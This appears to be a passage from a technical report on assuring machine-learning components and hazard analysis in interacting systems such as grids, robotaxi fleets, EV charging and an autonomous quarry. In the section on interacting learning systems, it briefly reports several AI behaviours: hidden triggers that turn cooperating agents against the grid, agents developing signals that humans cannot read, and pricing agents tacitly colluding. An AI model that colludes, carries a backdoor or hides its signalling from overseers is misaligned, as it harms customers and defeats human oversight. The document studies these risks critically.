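Neither of the two main failures described so far required machine learning. Fixed-rule relays spread the Iberian blackout, and a queue for human help held up Waymo's cars. Learned components can fail in the same ways, but they also bring four difficulties. Engineers use data to specify how the components behave, the components' errors depend on the situation, retraining can change much of what they do, and operators often install copies of one model across a whole fleet.

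### Behaviour specified by data

Programmers write conventional software from a specification of what it should do. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a data set largely replaces that specification in machine learning. To build a detector for road signs, developers collect images, label the signs in them and let an algorithm adjust the model until its answers closely match the labels. They hope the detector will also work on new images. A single frame from an HD camera contains more than six million numbers, so no dataset can include everything a car will meet. The detector may mistake a 60 mph sign for a 30 mph one. It may also read a sign correctly but misjudge its position, so that a car on a motorway brakes for a sign that applies only to the exit.

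Such errors are often concentrated in particular conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) used simulations of a self-parking car to learn rules for when it could operate safely. The rules depend on combinations of lighting, visibility, sun angle, speed and rain. At small sun angles and with visibility below about 4.8 km, the car was within its limits when its lighting was at most 60 lux but outside them when the lighting was brighter, which few engineers would have guessed. Some of the published rules contradict one another at higher speeds, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

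An average error rate can hide failures that are likely to happen together. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, but every miss happens in fog with a low sun, which accounts for 1% of encounters. In those conditions it misses one in 100, and on a foggy morning every car in the city may face those conditions at the same time.

Developers can collect more foggy images and retrain the model, but retraining may also change how it behaves in clear weather, because it uses the same parameters in both conditions. They therefore have to repeat the old tests. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that many applications depend on language models that another company maintains and can update without notice. The application's owner then cannot freeze the configuration that an assessor approved.

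An update can also remove a system-wide safety margin. In the price-driven market described earlier, swings in demand died away only while customers responded weakly enough to the price. If retrained charging software responded more strongly, the swings could grow, even though each charger might be saving its owner more money.

### Copies that fail together

Engineers often protect against errors with two channels, such as two separate detectors that can each make a car brake. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in 100 million demands. If a share β of each channel's failures comes from a cause that disables both, and p is the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail is about

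βp + (1 − β)²p².

With p at one in 10,000, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 million demands |
| 0.1% | Once in about 9 million |
| 1% | Once in about 1 million |
| 10% | Once in about 100,000 |
| All | Once in 10,000 |

When a tenth of the failures have a common cause, a joint failure therefore becomes about 1,000 times as likely. A third channel with the same weakness hardly helps, because the shared cause disables it too. In the last row, two copies of one model receive the same image, so the second copy adds no protection against the model's own errors.

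Separately developed models can also fail together. Suppose two detectors share no fault, but both are weak in the same 1% of situations, such as fog, where each misses one pedestrian in 100. Each detector fails once in 10,000 demands overall, but both fail together once in a million, a hundred times as often as independence would suggest. Engineers can measure joint failures by running both detectors on the same recorded scenes. To claim with 95% confidence that joint failures occur less than once in 100,000 scenes, they need about 300,000 representative scenes without one, which is feasible. For one in 100 million, they would need about 300 million scenes.

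A fleet raises the same problem on a larger scale. Imagine 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of stopping in traffic on a given evening. If the stops are independent, about ten cars stop each evening, and rarely more than 20. If a shared error causes all the stops, all 1,000 cars stop on one evening in 100 and none stop on the other 99. The average is ten cars per evening in both cases, but only the shared error would produce a stoppage like San Francisco's.

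Copying a model also has an advantage, because one repair can reach every car within days, while human drivers have to learn from their mistakes one by one. A company could run several different models to make joint failures less likely, but it would have to assure each one.

### Assuring one learned component

The best-developed public method for assuring a learned component is AMLAS, from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. For a pedestrian detector, they run roughly as follows:

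1. **Scope.** Engineers take the car's safety requirements and give the detector its share. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate this into something they can measure. The box that the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit.
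3. **Data.** They state what the data must contain, collect it and check it against that statement.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and check it on a separate set of internal test data.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on data that played no part in its training, and sometimes prove properties of it mathematically.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the car and test whether it still meets the requirements there.

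Each stage ends with a written argument, and together these arguments form the component's safety case. If a result is bad, the engineers may have to return to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians.

AMLAS starts from safety requirements that someone else has written. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that these requirements are correct, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption. This division is sensible when such a case exists. In a robotaxi fleet, for example, a useful requirement might be that a car requests remote help at most once every ten minutes during a blackout. To set that figure, engineers would have to study the fleet and its remote staff together, and AMLAS provides no step for doing so.

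AMLAS also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before deployment. Controllers for grids and fleets often use reinforcement learning instead, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. AMLAS does not directly apply to this kind of learning, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it. The paper's running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding with anything, which is very different from controlling a national grid.

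### Assuring the autonomous system around it

A companion method, SACE, covers the complete autonomous system. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out its eight stages. Engineers of a robotaxi would first define where and how it will operate. They would then look for hazardous scenarios by examining its decisions and its interactions with its surroundings, and define a safe operating concept, such as a lower speed near crossings. In the fourth and fifth stages, they would turn this concept into safety requirements and check that the design preserves them at every level. In the sixth, they would look for dangerous failures that the design itself could introduce.

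The seventh stage deals with situations outside the intended operating context. The engineers must show that the car recognises when it is leaving that context and define a strategy that keeps the risk low when it does. In the eighth stage, they verify the car against its requirements.

SACE covers more of a system's surroundings than AMLAS does, but it still leaves much of them for others to address. It assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists, and its activities end before the system enters service. It considers how one autonomous system interacts with others, but not the additional safety implications when several collaborate. It also assumes that common-cause failures are analysed, but as part of developing that one system. A team could therefore complete all eight stages and show that a single car stops safely at a dark junction without considering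 what happens when hundreds of cars stop.

ISO/PAS 8800, the road-vehicle industry's guidance on AI, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive the requirements for an AI system from several inputs, including a definition of the data it may receive and any weaknesses found during operation. Developers can use those weaknesses to correct their original analysis.

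*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as covering AI-based safety systems within the vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the guidance assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has a sound way of doing this for level 3 cars, which rely on a human to take over.

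An AI component that is safe for its own vehicle can still affect other systems. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together to a model that estimates how much charge a car's battery holds. This kind of analysis can establish that the estimate is safe for the car. But if an update made 100,000 cars slightly underestimate their charge, many owners would plug in sooner, and the evening load on the grid would rise without any car being unsafe.

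*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) criticises the focus on individual models. A model can do well on benchmarks while the complete machine behaves incorrectly, because information can be lost or altered at every step from sensor to model to action. The paper proposes writing down what each part assumes and guarantees at its boundaries with other parts. In a system-of-systems, many of these boundaries lie between companies, which makes such statements more useful but also harder to obtain.

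### When learning systems adapt to one another

When several learning systems share a grid or a market, each learns from the others' behaviour, which changes as they learn too. Testing a system alongside the others today may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will perform alongside them next month.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from a Fraunhofer institute in Berlin, applies this idea to a hypothetical worst case in a smart grid. In this scenario, AI agents manage homes, groups of small generators, control centres and trade between countries. The table gives the scenario's main steps and some of the evidence the study cites for them.

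| Step | What happens in the scenario | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised adaptation | Agents learn to manage load, forecast and respond to prices, with no overall coordination | Deep-learning forecasts for small local grids |
| Emergent signalling | Agents that each see only part of the grid develop their own signals | A learned method that cut messages by up to 30–40% while keeping voltage stable |
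| Opacity | Engineers cannot interpret the signals or say what normal traffic looks like | Attempts at machine translation of learned signals, which sometimes invented details |
| Fragility | Coordination suits familiar conditions and breaks down in new ones | Learned signals that small changes in the task or team disrupt |
| Collapse of cooperation | An attacker or a fault sends misleading signals, and the agents work against the grid | Hidden triggers that made cooperating agents choose their worst action |
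| Cascade | Failures spread between the power and communication networks | Italy's 2003 blackout and the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid |

The least familiar step is emergent signalling, in which components learn to use signals that nobody programmed. Suppose two learning controllers each manage a large battery on the same weak power line, and both lose money when the line overloads. One might learn to pause its charging for a second before it starts to discharge, and the other might learn to delay its own discharge when it detects the pause. A technician who saw the pause in the data might take it for noise. If an update smoothed out short pauses, both batteries could discharge at once and overload the line.

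Each step is plausible, but the evidence comes from different systems, and the study does not estimate how likely the whole chain is. The blackouts in Italy and Ukraine show that failures can spread between networks, but learning agents did not cause them. Opacity also need not make the grid fragile, since a signal that humans cannot read may still work reliably. Engineers could test this in simulation by blocking or distorting the signals and checking whether the grid remains stable.

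There is more direct evidence that learning agents can coordinate through prices. When one company's pricing software raises its price slightly, a competitor's software may learn that matching the increase earns more than undercutting it. The higher price is then profitable for the first company, and its software may raise it again. Darius and colleagues report an experiment by Paudel and Das, who used reinforcement learning to model competing providers of electric-car charging. The providers' scores on a "Tacit Collusion Index" ranged from 0.14 to 0.45, which Darius and colleagues interpret as moderate collusion.

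This was a simulated market, and overcharging drivers is not in itself a safety failure. But the result suggests that separately trained agents can adopt a common pattern of behaviour without exchanging messages. Competitors that buy their software from the same supplier may do so more easily, and they would also share any errors in that software.

### Learning to run a simulated grid

Many recent experiments with learned grid control use Grid2Op, a simulator also used in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. A controller can change how power flows through the grid by rearranging the connections between lines, generators and loads at a substation. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025) explains that blackouts in the simulator mostly begin with an overloaded line. The simulator disconnects the line, which can leave the remaining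 lines unable to meet demand. A controller's score is the number of time steps the grid survives.

Machine learning suits this task because there are so many options. If a substation can connect each of ten elements to either of two busbars (the conductors where lines meet), it has 512 distinct arrangements. Thirty such substations give 15,360 possible actions at each step, even though the simulator lets a controller change only one substation at a time. Looking two steps ahead means comparing about 236 million sequences.

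Two studies from April 2026 illustrate how researchers test such controllers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) uses a grid with 59 lines and 37 loads, where simple control policies often lead to cascades of overloads. Each run lasts at most 200 steps and ends early if the grid collapses. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) compares its controller with random actions, a standard learned controller, and a method that simulates every candidate action one step ahead. On its 118-node grid, the study replaces the simulation method with a version of the program that won a 2023 competition. That program is demanding to compare against because specialists had tuned it to that grid. The study also measures decision time in milliseconds.

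These experiments are a fair test of one operator managing overloads, but not of agents that work for competing companies, since the controller's aim is to keep the whole grid running. A time step in the competition grids usually represents five minutes, whereas the last phase of the Iberian collapse took less than two minutes. That collapse also began with high voltage rather than overloaded lines, so a controller could score well on survival time without ever facing a similar failure.

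### What AI decides in control rooms now

American control rooms mostly use AI for advice. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C., held a meeting on AI in October 2026. *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) lists possible uses such as planning outages, improving forecasts and training operators. PJM already uses an AI tool to check applications from new power plants, including whether a developer has secured the land. But Khan, PJM's chief strategy officer, writes that PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever.

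The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, describes a similar role for machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), where forecasts and recommendations help operators decide faster. According to Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026), ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new grid connections. The federal government wants to bring AI closer to live operation and, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), is funding tools that support operators in real time.

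Poor records are one obstacle to giving AI more authority. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. One expert said most of them could not reconstruct what information an AI system had used or why it had acted as it did. Investigators would need that information after an incident like the Iberian blackout.

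Advice can still cause a shared failure. If two neighbouring operators use the same weather model and it overestimates the wind, each may plan to import power that the other will not have. Operators may also come to accept recommendations without checking them. Hawkins and colleagues say engineers should consider this tendency, known as automation bias, when they count on human oversight. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that auditors in New York have warned of a "growing dependency" on AI among utilities. Companies that trade power or manage batteries also make automated decisions that affect the grid, and they are not bound by the control room's caution.

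### The case for faster AI control

Keeping humans in charge has its own dangers. Operators were too slow to stop the Iberian collapse, and Waymo's cars blocked streets while waiting for human confirmation. Waymo's crash record suggests that learned driving can be much safer than human driving. Emergencies also overload people with information. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that even regular weather can set off many alarms. An AI system that found the important alarm and acted on it within a second could prevent a failure that no human would catch in time.

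The argument is strong for automation but weaker for learning. In the simulations of the Iberian blackout, conventional voltage control at solar plants stopped the cascade, and engineers can check such a controller much more easily than a learned one. When the right response is known in advance, a fixed rule is usually the better choice. Learning is more useful when the right action depends on the state of the whole grid and must be found among thousands of options within minutes, as in the switching problem above.

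Supporters of AI control would need to show that it prevents more blackouts than it causes. Suppose a grid suffers a major blackout once in ten years on average, and an AI controller would prevent nine out of ten of them. The controller is worth having if it causes fewer than 0.09 equally severe blackouts a year, or about one in eleven years. By the rule for failure-free testing given earlier, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 33 years of operation without a blackout caused by the controller. No operator will wait that long, but about 17,500 simulated runs of 200 five-minute steps would cover the same length of time. The result would depend on how well the simulator represented rare events and the behaviour of other companies' equipment.

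Operators could start by letting the AI choose only among actions that a simpler program has checked against known limits. This would prevent many mistakes, but the program can check only the limits that someone has given it. If it checked only the load on each power line, it would approve an action that relieved an overload by pushing the voltage too high.

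## Can hazards that arise from interaction be found in advance?

Engineers use hazard analysis to identify the limits a system must keep to, ideally before it runs. To prevent emergent failures, they must find hazards that arise while every part works as specified, but two of the most common methods start by assuming that something breaks.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. An analyst lists a system's components, asks how each could fail and traces the effects. Fault tree analysis, described earlier, works from the top down, starting with the accident.

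In the winter scene, a hundred depots start charging within the same minute because the price has fallen. An FMEA of a charger would have rows for failing to start, overheating or not stopping, but none for starting at ten o'clock as instructed. An analyst drawing a fault tree for a sudden fall in frequency could add a branch for a hundred depots starting together, but only after thinking of it. Both methods are still useful for failures of parts such as brakes and relays.

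### Analysing control instead of failure

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as the result of unsafe control. Analysts ask when a command would be dangerous, even if the sender and receiver both work properly.

Suppose a company, called an aggregator, controls 50,000 household batteries for a grid operator. Each battery delivers up to 5 kW and stores 10 kWh, so together they can supply 250 MW for two hours.

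The first step is to define the losses and hazards. The losses to prevent are power cuts, damaged equipment and injuries. One hazard is a change in grid frequency that is too fast for the operator's reserves. Another is excessive voltage on a residential street.

**The second step is to draw the control structure.** The grid operator asks the aggregator for power, the aggregator sends commands to the batteries, and the batteries report their charge. The local distribution company is responsible for the voltage on each street, but it has no link to the aggregator. The diagram can reveal this gap before anyone examines the individual commands.

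**Step 3: identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts test each command against four guide phrases. For the command to discharge at full power, they might find:

| The command is | Unsafe situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Solar panels have already pushed the street's voltage close to its limit | The voltage rises too high |
| Not given | A power station has tripped and the operator is relying on the batteries | The frequency keeps falling |
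| Given too late | Other reserves have already replaced the power station | A surplus pushes the frequency up |
| Held too long | All the batteries started full, so they run out together | The grid loses 250 MW at once |

On the example grid from the first section, losing 250 MW would initially make the frequency fall by about 0.05 hertz per second. The operator could manage this on a quiet day, but power was already short, so it called on the batteries.

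The last row leads to the constraint that the aggregator must reduce the total discharge by no more than 10 MW per minute and finish before the batteries are empty. At that rate, going from 250 MW to zero takes 25 minutes and uses about 52 MWh. The aggregator therefore has to start reducing the discharge when about a tenth of the stored energy remains, roughly an hour and three-quarters after the discharge begins.

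**Step 4: identify loss scenarios.** Analysts ask why the aggregator might break the constraint. If the batteries report their charge every 15 minutes, each can lose an eighth of its capacity between reports, which is more than the tenth needed for a gradual stop. The aggregator could therefore begin the stop too late even if every device works as designed. More frequent reports or a larger margin would fix this.

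This analysis covers one aggregator. If five follow the same constraint and stop together, supply falls by 50 MW per minute. Analysts could include all five in the diagram only if they knew the other four existed. Čaušević's *A Risk and Threat Assessment Approaches Overview in Autonomous Systems of Systems* notes that risk analysis starts from a definition of the system, although the boundaries of a system-of-systems are hard to define.

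### Driverless haulers in a quarry

A Swedish project called SUCCESS tried several methods on a quarry where driverless electric haulers work alongside people. Mälardalen University led it from December 2018 to October 2020, with Volvo Construction Equipment and the company Safety Integrity as partners.

In the quarry, an excavator feeds blasted rock into a crusher. The haulers collect the crushed rock from the crusher's conveyor or from a human-driven wheel loader and carry it to a second crusher. A central server sends each hauler its missions. A worker with a remote control can take over one hauler at a time, for example to remove it for repair.

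A site manager oversees the whole quarry through the server, so the quarry is close to a directed system-of-systems. The researchers could therefore study interactions without first getting information from competing owners. Their results come from an easier case than a city or a national grid.

In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat began by applying STPA to the remote control and identified 15 unsafe control actions in the first brainstorming session. In one, the server commands a hauler to switch to remote control when nobody has requested it, and the hauler may then move without anyone controlling it.

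STPA examines one control action at a time, so it can miss hazards that depend on a combination of actions or on the states of several machines. To look for these, the researchers used Petri nets, diagrams in which circles represent possible states and tokens mark the current ones, moving between circles when events occur. The researchers drew separate nets for the hauler, the remote control and the server, then joined them and simulated the result with different communication delays.

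In one simulation, the hauler had tokens in both its automatic and remote-controlled states. A real hauler cannot be in both, but this result led the researchers to a realistic sequence. A worker hands a hauler back to the server by mistake and immediately asks for it again. The server has already sent the command to return to automatic mode, and the two messages cross in transit. The hauler can end up in a different mode from the one the server has recorded, even though every message is valid.

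This example had only one hauler with two states. The researchers warn that nets for larger systems become very complex and that it is hard to show that a net is correct.

The final report of the SUCCESS Project Team (2020) sorts hazards by type and describes how well STPA found each:

| Type of hazard | Result with STPA |
|---|---|
| Interface: a message is missing, unwanted or badly timed | Found |
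| Interoperability: sender and receiver interpret a message differently | Found if analysts add a guideword for it |
| Reconfiguration: routes, machines or tasks change | Found only to a limited extent |
| Resource and proximity: members share resources or work close together | Not directly found, because the control diagram leaves this information out |

The most serious weakness of this analysis for a dynamic system-of-systems is that analysts would have to revisit the whole diagram and re-examine the control actions whenever the quarry's layout or tasks changed. The team expected this to take "huge efforts", and the quarry might need to change from one day to the next.

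### Describing the whole site

The researchers then developed SafeSoS, a procedure for recording the information that a hazard analysis needs. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, divide the description into three levels, each covering structure and behaviour:

| Level | Structure | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Macro: the site and its surroundings | Machines, weather, workers, visitors and rescue teams | How people use the site, and its states, such as morning start-up |
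| Meso: links between members | Servers and communication channels | Messages, human interactions and dependencies between members' states |
| Micro: one member | Internal parts that affect the whole, such as the remote emergency stop | Timing, states and messages |

Studying the system at the macro level can reveal hazards that an analyst examining one hauler would probably overlook. For example, a rescue team that enters the quarry to help an injured worker is in danger if the haulers are still running.

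Analysts then apply guidewords from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method first used for chemical plants. Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat, in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, give four examples:

- **NO:** an expected message or action does not occur.
- **MORE:** there is too much of something, such as speed or the number of machines on the site.
- **LATE:** a hauler's position reaches the server late, or staff are slow to notice an intruder.
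- **INCORRECT:** a message has the wrong content. For example, a mission arrives on time and has the right length, but lists the wrong positions.

In a more detailed HAZOP, the researchers examined eight systems in the quarry. They found that a hauler could come too close to the wheel loader if data on the loader's position arrived late. They also found that the server could send a mission to the wrong hauler, which might then enter an area where people were working.

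Some of the proposed remedies are weak. In the table of results, the cause of the misdirected mission is a wrong human command that the site's management system failed to detect, and the proposed remedy is an "efficient networking protocol". A better network would still deliver the wrong command. Checking that the mission suits the hauler's position and load would address the cause more directly.

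The team also drew fault trees for injury, machine damage and mission failure, using hazards from the other analyses. The tree for injury traces it to failures of cameras, satellite positioning, brakes and communication, and to bad weather. The tree helps to organise these causes, but it did not independently test whether fault trees would have found the hazards.

### Three runs in a digital twin

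The team also adapted Volvo's training simulators into a digital twin, a simulation of the quarry's machines and how they work together. The report describes three runs, each with two haulers.

In the first run, both haulers had correct missions and finished them without trouble. In the second, the researchers gave one hauler a wrong section of road. It took an unplanned route and finished late without hitting anything, but it could have met other people or machines on the way.

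In the third run, a wrong mission sent one hauler along a fast road towards the other. The haulers had collision avoidance, but they collided because there was too little time to brake. Suppose, for example, that a hauler can stop within 20 metres and detects obstacles 30 metres ahead. It will stop before it reaches a rock, but two such haulers driving towards each other need 40 metres between them to stop, so a test with a stationary obstacle would not reveal the problem.

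The third run is good evidence that collision avoidance on each hauler cannot make up for every wrong mission. But the researchers had already identified wrong missions as a hazard and chose which ones to simulate. They report that work with the digital twin revealed additional hazards. They say their safety functions need more detailed evaluation before Volvo could use them in real machines.

The researchers could not measure what share of the quarry's hazards they had found, because nobody had a complete list to compare with. They believe they might have overlooked many risks without their method, including some in the remote takeover. Their belief is credible because they knew the machines well, but they were judging their own method.

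Later work from the same group doesn't settle which method finds the most hazards. *A Structured Safety Analysis Process for Systems-of-Systems (SafeSoS)* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, 2022) applies five methods, including fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, to one industrial case. Baumgart's doctoral thesis, *Safety Analysis of Systems-of-Systems*, concludes that interaction creates hazards that engineers cannot identify by analysing a single system. A fair comparison would give each team a different method but the same system and the same number of hours, because when one group applies several methods in turn, what it learns from the first helps with the next.

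### Searching with simulation

The researchers picked the missions for the quarry runs by hand. Researchers at the University of York had earlier tried to make the search more systematic with multi-agent simulation, in which each member of a system follows its own rules and interacts with the others. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (2006), Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly simulated a military system-of-systems and used machine learning to extract possible causes from the results.

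Learning is useful here because analysts may not know in advance which of a system's many features affect safety. In a quarry, for instance, an algorithm might find that most simulated collisions happen when the wheel loader moves its loading point while two haulers are waiting. Engineers would still need to test whether moving the loading point causes the collisions or just tends to happen at the same busy times.

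Simulation can also support a human team. Downes (2013), in *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, proposed improving HAZOP with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs. The results would update the team's estimates of how causes lead to effects.

Simulating random shifts is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one quarry shift in a million ends in a collision, researchers need about three million simulated shifts for a 95% chance of seeing one. A guided search concentrates on near misses. It might start with 1,000 random shifts, select the 100 in which two haulers came closest to each other, and simulate 1,000 variations of those. If each round selects the most dangerous tenth, six rounds reach events with a probability of about 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million, after 6,000 runs.

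The work at York moved in this direction, according to Alexander's list of publications. From 2011 he and his colleagues published on automated searches for hazards in air traffic. In 2014 they used evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the most promising cases, to test collision avoidance. By 2017 they were evolving test environments to expose faults in robot swarms.

Which hazards a search finds depends on what it counts as a near miss. A search that ranked simulated events by the voltage on Spain's 400 kV lines would have missed the trip at Granada, because the relay there measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer. Albustami and Taha's screening method avoids this problem by using the voltage at each relay.

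### What a simulation leaves out

Each owner in a system-of-systems holds only part of the overall model. Co-simulation lets each owner supply a model of its own system, while a coordinating program passes values between the models at set intervals. A charging company could provide a sealed model that calculates its load at any price without revealing its software. The other owners would have to trust that the model matches the current product.

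How often the models exchange values also affects the result. If they do so once a second, the simulated timing of an event can be wrong by up to a second. That hardly matters for a queue of robotaxis, but on a grid, a relay may reset only milliseconds before it would have disconnected a plant, so a small timing error could change whether a cascade starts in the simulation.

A simulated accident shows that a hazard exists in the model, but engineers then have to check whether it exists in the real system. For example, the simulated collisions between cars with cruise control might not happen to real cars, which have automatic emergency braking.

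Simulated runs without an accident are weaker evidence. The rule for failure-free testing applies to them only if the simulated shifts are a random sample that represents real shifts. If the model contains no rescue vehicles, more runs will never reveal a collision with one. The rule doesn't apply to a guided search that finds no accident, because the search doesn't select runs at random.

Models can also underestimate a known danger. The cruise control model made the slowdown too mild, so a search that used it could have classified a dangerous line of cars as safe.

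Mistaken assumptions about a system's surroundings are especially hard to find this way, because engineers tend to build the same assumptions into the model. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Ireland, Innes and colleagues, 2023) combines STPA with formal modelling and simulation to look for accidents that such assumptions could cause. The method has been tried only as a proof of concept on a simple car door lock, so it is too early to say how well it would work on a grid.

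### Are emergent failures unpredictable in principle?

Philosophers use the term weak emergence for the claim that people can work out the behaviour of a whole from its parts, but only by simulating it step by step. This would make these failures laborious to predict, but still possible. Some descriptions of emergence suggest a stronger and less plausible claim, that nobody could predict the failures even with perfect information about the parts.

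Several of the failures described earlier can be found in advance without a simulation. A short calculation shows whether customers' responses to prices will produce growing swings, and a formula gives the condition for string stability. Engineers can use these results to limit how fast a charger ramps or to lengthen the gap between cars, even though neither method predicts when the next power surge or traffic jam will happen.

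Engineers also don't need to predict every chain of events. *Engineering Safety-Critical Complex Systems* (Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, 2008) describes hazards as a view people impose on a system to manage the huge number of possible accidents and causes. "More than 500 MW of load starts within ten seconds" is a hazard whether the cause is a tariff, a software update or a product that doesn't exist yet. Defining hazards this broadly helps with unknown future members, but it gives engineers fewer clues about how to prevent the hazards.

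The history of the two main cases also counts against the strong claim. Red Eléctrica had counted power plants tripping on high voltage before the Iberian blackout, and San Francisco officials had documented robotaxis blocking traffic years before the power cut. But nobody had both the task of studying the combination and the data to do so. There was no reliable record of the Spanish relay settings, and the city did not control how many remote assistants Waymo employed.

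Such warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. A fair test would also require counting the warnings that came to nothing and determining whether analysts could have picked out the important ones beforehand. The evidence suggests that people could have foreseen the main weaknesses in both cases, but probably not the exact sequence in which they would combine.

Even a well-informed team cannot know that its list of hazards is complete. Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, point out that no deterministic method exists for finding a system's set of hazards. This is also true of a single machine, so incompleteness alone is not a reason to treat systems-of-systems as impossible to analyse.

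The amount of work required is a more practical limit. *Using the Unified Architecture Framework to perform hazard analysis* (Kihlström, Hause and Fröberg, 2023) describes hazard analysis as laborious and expensive even for individual systems, and says that collaboration between systems complicates it further. Suppose that 20 members each send five kinds of message to every other member. Testing each message against STPA's four guide phrases would then involve 7,600 questions. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 32 working weeks, which is feasible for a national grid. But a 21st member would add 800 questions, or more than three weeks of work, and the existing members may change their software before the analyst has finished.

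## What must systems tell each other to cooperate safely?

Analysing how twenty systems interact can take months, and each new system adds weeks. Makers could instead analyse their own products in advance and store the results in a form that other systems can read. When two products connected, their computers would compare these results to work out which kinds of cooperation are safe. This requires the systems to exchange more than ordinary operating data.

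Interoperability is the ability of systems to exchange and use information. For safety, it helps to separate three levels: the message arrives intact, both sides give it the same meaning, and the receiver knows how far to rely on it when a mistake could hurt someone. *Beyond connected cars* (Pelliccione, Knauss and colleagues, 2020), a study with Volvo Cars and its suppliers, lists similar needs: unambiguous interpretation of shared data, agreement on how to use it, and techniques to stop failures from cascading.

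For example, a European car charger may receive a 16-ampere limit without transmission errors but apply it differently from how the sender intended. If the sender calculates the limit for a single phase, it allows for a draw of at most 3.7 kW, but if the charger applies the limit to each of three phases, the car can draw 11 kW. Even when both systems interpret the limit the same way, the sender still has no information about how quickly the charger will respond or how often it will fail to.

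### Where cars meet the grid

ISO 15118 is the main international standard for communication between an electric car and its charger. The car can report how much energy it needs, when it will leave and how much power it can accept, and the charger can reply with limits and prices. The Open Charge Point Protocol (OCPP), which an industry alliance maintains, connects the charger to the company that operates it. Grid connection rules apply where the site joins the network. In Germany, for instance, grid operators may temporarily reduce the power of newer home chargers to 4.2 kW each to prevent a local overload.

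| Connection | Carrying the message | Agreeing on its meaning | Knowing how far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car to charger (ISO 15118) | Covered | Energy needed, departure time, limits, prices | Identity and encryption only |
| Charger to operating company (OCPP) | Covered | Charging schedules, meter readings, faults | Identity and encryption only |
| Site to grid (connection rules) | Varies by country | Required behaviour at the connection point | Mostly checks before or at connection |

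Suppose forty cars are charging at a depot at 10 kW each, and the local grid company needs the depot to halve its load within ten seconds. It asks the charging company, which sends each charger a lower limit, and all forty chargers accept. Their acceptance confirms that they received a valid schedule, but not that the cars have reduced their current. If a charger had lost its connection during the session, it would not have received the lower limit, and under version 1.6 of OCPP it would have kept following the schedule it already had.

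To rely on the depot in an emergency, the grid company would need to know how long the whole chain takes, how often it fails and whether one fault could make all forty chargers ignore the limit. The two communication standards have no agreed way to express this. The digital certificates in ISO 15118 can identify a driver's charging contract so that payment is automatic, but they don't show how reliably the car follows a limit.

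Each sector also has its own reference architecture, a standard plan for describing systems and the connections between them. The Smart Grid Architecture Model (SGAM) sorts a grid's equipment, communication, data, functions and business aims into layers. RAMI 4.0 uses similar layers for connected factories and adds each product's life cycle. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) standards define radio messages in which cars broadcast their position and speed several times a second.

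SGAM represents an electric car as a load or a battery, while a V2X message represents it as a moving object with a position and heading. Neither description connects the car's place in traffic with its effect on a transformer. Researchers also seldom combine the sector models. *Runtime Composition in Dynamic System of Systems* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 studies on connecting systems during operation. It lists SGAM among the tools in three of the studies and RAMI 4.0 in one of those three.

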